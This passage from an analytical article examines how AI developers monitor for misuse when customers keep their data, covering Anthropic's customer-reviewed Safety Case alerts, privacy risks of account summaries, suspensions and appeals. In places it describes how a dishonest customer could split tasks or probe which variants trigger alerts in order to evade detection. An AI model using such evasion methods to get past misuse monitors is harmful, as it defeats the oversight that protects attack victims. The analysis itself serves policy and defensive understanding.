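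More is known about EFS because customers can already use it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include prompts, responses and Claude's reasoning. The reasoning could help a monitor interpret an agent's actions. The customer must keep this material for 30 days, so "zero data retention" here means only that Anthropic doesn't keep it.

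*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a Safety Case, the alert that EFS creates, contains no prompts or responses, so companies can send it to the software they already use for security alerts. To judge the case, the customer's staff have to use ID numbers to find the flagged transcripts. It isn't clear how they then read the transcripts, because Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. A company that keeps separate logs could presumably check those instead.

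On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data stays within its environment. EFS covers requests to Anthropic's main programming interface, but not uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. Exame describes these as data that other features store, so they may be monitored but lack the promise of zero retention. Lacking either one could matter a great deal to a company that runs long agent tasks.

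The transition left another gap. In August, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but in September it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. AWS extends this to the end of December on Bedrock. So for several months, some of Anthropic's largest customers could apparently use these models with only request-by-request screening. This may have been a reasonable risk with established companies, but their credentials can be stolen too, and Anthropic had given stolen business credentials as a reason for monitoring.

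### When the customer does the reviewing

Moving the review to the customer should make some verdicts more accurate, because the customer's staff, like Snowflake's reviewers, can find out who authorized a piece of work. A bank's security team can ask the engineer who ran a suspicious network scan whether it was authorized and by whom, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic might see only the scan. The bank's staff are also already cleared to read material that its rules keep from outsiders, such as privileged legal advice.

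The arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a company's API key, the company wants to know, and it can cancel the key without losing its own access. The company also wants to know if one of its agents breaks into an internal database that nobody told it to open.

Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts, and Abdullahi reports that the customer's team should respond within seven calendar days. If the alerts were as imprecise as Snowflake's, the team would investigate about 29 alerts for every confirmed case. Seven days is also a long time in an attack that sends several requests per second. Anthropic's real-time safeguards stay on, but a divided attack is designed to get past them.

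The obvious weakness is that the customer may itself be misusing the model. Anthropic cites the GTG-10007 campaign to explain why it needs to look for patterns across requests. If the group behind that campaign had been an EFS customer, the Safety Cases would have gone to the attackers. Similarly, the researcher who redesigned toxins worked for a national research program, and an alert to its security office might have reached people who approved of the work.

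A dishonest customer could use the alerts to learn how to avoid detection. It could split the same task in several ways, see which versions produced a Safety Case, and keep using one that didn't.

Anthropic still has some information in this situation, because it receives its own alert. If a customer had ten serious alerts in a month and dismissed them all as authorized work, Anthropic would have good reason to ask questions. But a security firm that tests other companies' defenses might produce the same record. When most flags are false alarms, banning customers based only on a category and a severity rating would punish many innocent ones, but accepting every explanation would let real misuse continue.

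A lot therefore depends on which customers the developer admits. A click farm would probably struggle to pass for a bank, but a state research institute or a real company that also commits crimes might look like a legitimate customer. Exame reports only that eligibility depends on the organization and its agreements with Anthropic.

Separate storage could also make it harder to connect misuse across organizations. The Iranian malware developer worked through 16 organizations registered on Claude. If each had kept its records under its own keys, the monitor would have needed access to all 16 stores to connect the work. Anthropic says effective detection has to correlate data across accounts, but it doesn't say whether EFS can do this across customers.

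An alert without content may not identify the victims. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organizations, and a developer that knew only "cyberattack, high severity" couldn't warn any of them. The customer whose account the attacker used would have to warn them, and might be reluctant to admit that the attack came through its account.

### Profiles of people who did nothing wrong

A usage summary can reveal things that no single conversation does. Suppose an employee asks Claude about the side effects of an antidepressant in March, about giving notice on a flat in April, and for help with a cover letter in May. Someone who read all three conversations might conclude that the employee is depressed and planning to leave both the city and the company. A misuse monitor doesn't need to know this, but a model told to describe an account's different kinds of activity might well include it. Clio's minimum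 cluster sizes can't prevent this, because a usage summary describes one account by design.

The usual reply is that summaries reduce how much people read. With a summary, a person reviewing the click farm might read a 1,000-token report and 20 of the 400 original interactions, or about 5% of the text, instead of up to 20 million tokens. They would read nothing from most other accounts.

This is a good answer if people would otherwise read everything. But without summaries, realistically, nobody would read most innocent customers' conversations, and no profile of those customers would exist. Summarization creates a profile, though probably nobody will read it. Some people would consider this harmless because only software has processed the text.

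The harm depends largely on what happens to the profile later. A thief would find it easier to use than the original records, because a model has already picked out the main points. A court could demand it, or someone with authorized access could misuse it. According to The Next Web, the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

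A developer can limit the damage by deleting summaries as soon as it deletes the originals. Anthropic's June policy sets a 30-day limit for prompts and outputs but doesn't mention summaries of them. The developer could also tell the model to leave out personal details irrelevant to harm, but it is hard to know in advance which details those are. For example, the nurse who asks about overdoses looks innocent because the summary mentions her job.

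Storing the records with a business customer protects them from the developer's staff but may expose employees' AI use to their employer. According to Anthropic, businesses have long monitored their staff for insider risk and now want help monitoring agents. An employee might mind a report going to their manager much more than one going to a stranger at an AI company. The protected format should at least make it harder for managers to browse the records.

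### Warnings, suspensions and reports to the authorities

After confirming misuse, a business customer can discipline an employee, cancel a key or shut down an agent. The developer can cut off the whole business. In its guidance for companies that build on Claude, Anthropic warns that breaking its rules may lead to suspension or termination. It also suggests giving each user an ID, similar to OpenAI's safety identifiers, although companies don't have to share these IDs with Anthropic.

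For individual accounts, C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists warnings and terminations for repeated violations among Anthropic's measures.

If AWS's systems identify a potential violation, AWS may first email the customer to ask how it uses the service, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't reply. This seems a sensible way to deal with patterns that have an innocent explanation outside the records. A company that tests advertisements could send a contract with its client for AWS to confirm, while a click farm would have to invent a client. This only works if the email reaches someone, and AWS tells customers to keep their contact address current and monitored.

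Child sexual abuse material is an exception to the limits on human review. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under ZDR. AWS may also store and review suspected material and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. Neither company describes a similar exception for cyberattacks or weapons. If the developer's staff can't read the content, they would have little to give the police beyond the customer's name and a category of harm.

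### Appeals

A customer that appeals under Private Safety Processing can choose to share the relevant content with OpenAI. This would be enough for many companies, but a law firm might have to reveal privileged documents to prove that it had done nothing wrong, and it chose ZDR to avoid such disclosures. The customer also decides what to share, so a guilty one could leave out the worst conversations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given few details about how it will handle false positives.

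EFS lets the customer explain itself when it reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't appear to have described a separate appeal for a customer that disagrees with the outcome.

An appeal works better if the account's owner knows the accusation. An advertisement tester could answer the accusation "Your account appears to be clicking on advertisements to defraud advertisers." If the developer shared the whole usage summary, the tester could also correct its mistakes, but a click farm would learn that its varied waiting times had exposed it. A developer could reasonably disclose the suspected offense and its approximate dates without revealing its reasoning.

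Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the total for the previous six months. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans, and Anthropic reversed about 0.4%.

This doesn't mean 99.6% of the bans were correct, because some innocent users presumably gave up or didn't know they could appeal. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people or organizations would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, since people who create accounts to send spam have little reason to appeal, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

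Human review is much more practical for appeals than for bans, since a team of 46 could spend ten minutes on each of the roughly 2,200 appeals a day. The totals don't show how many appeals received human review.

A person reviewing an appeal also needs to see the customer's ordinary conversations, which put the flagged ones in context. Anthropic's June policy lets the company keep flagged content for more than 30 days, but the ordinary conversations may already be gone when a customer appeals late. If the nurse appealed after six weeks, the reviewer might find her ten questions about overdoses but none of the other 490 that show she works in a hospital.
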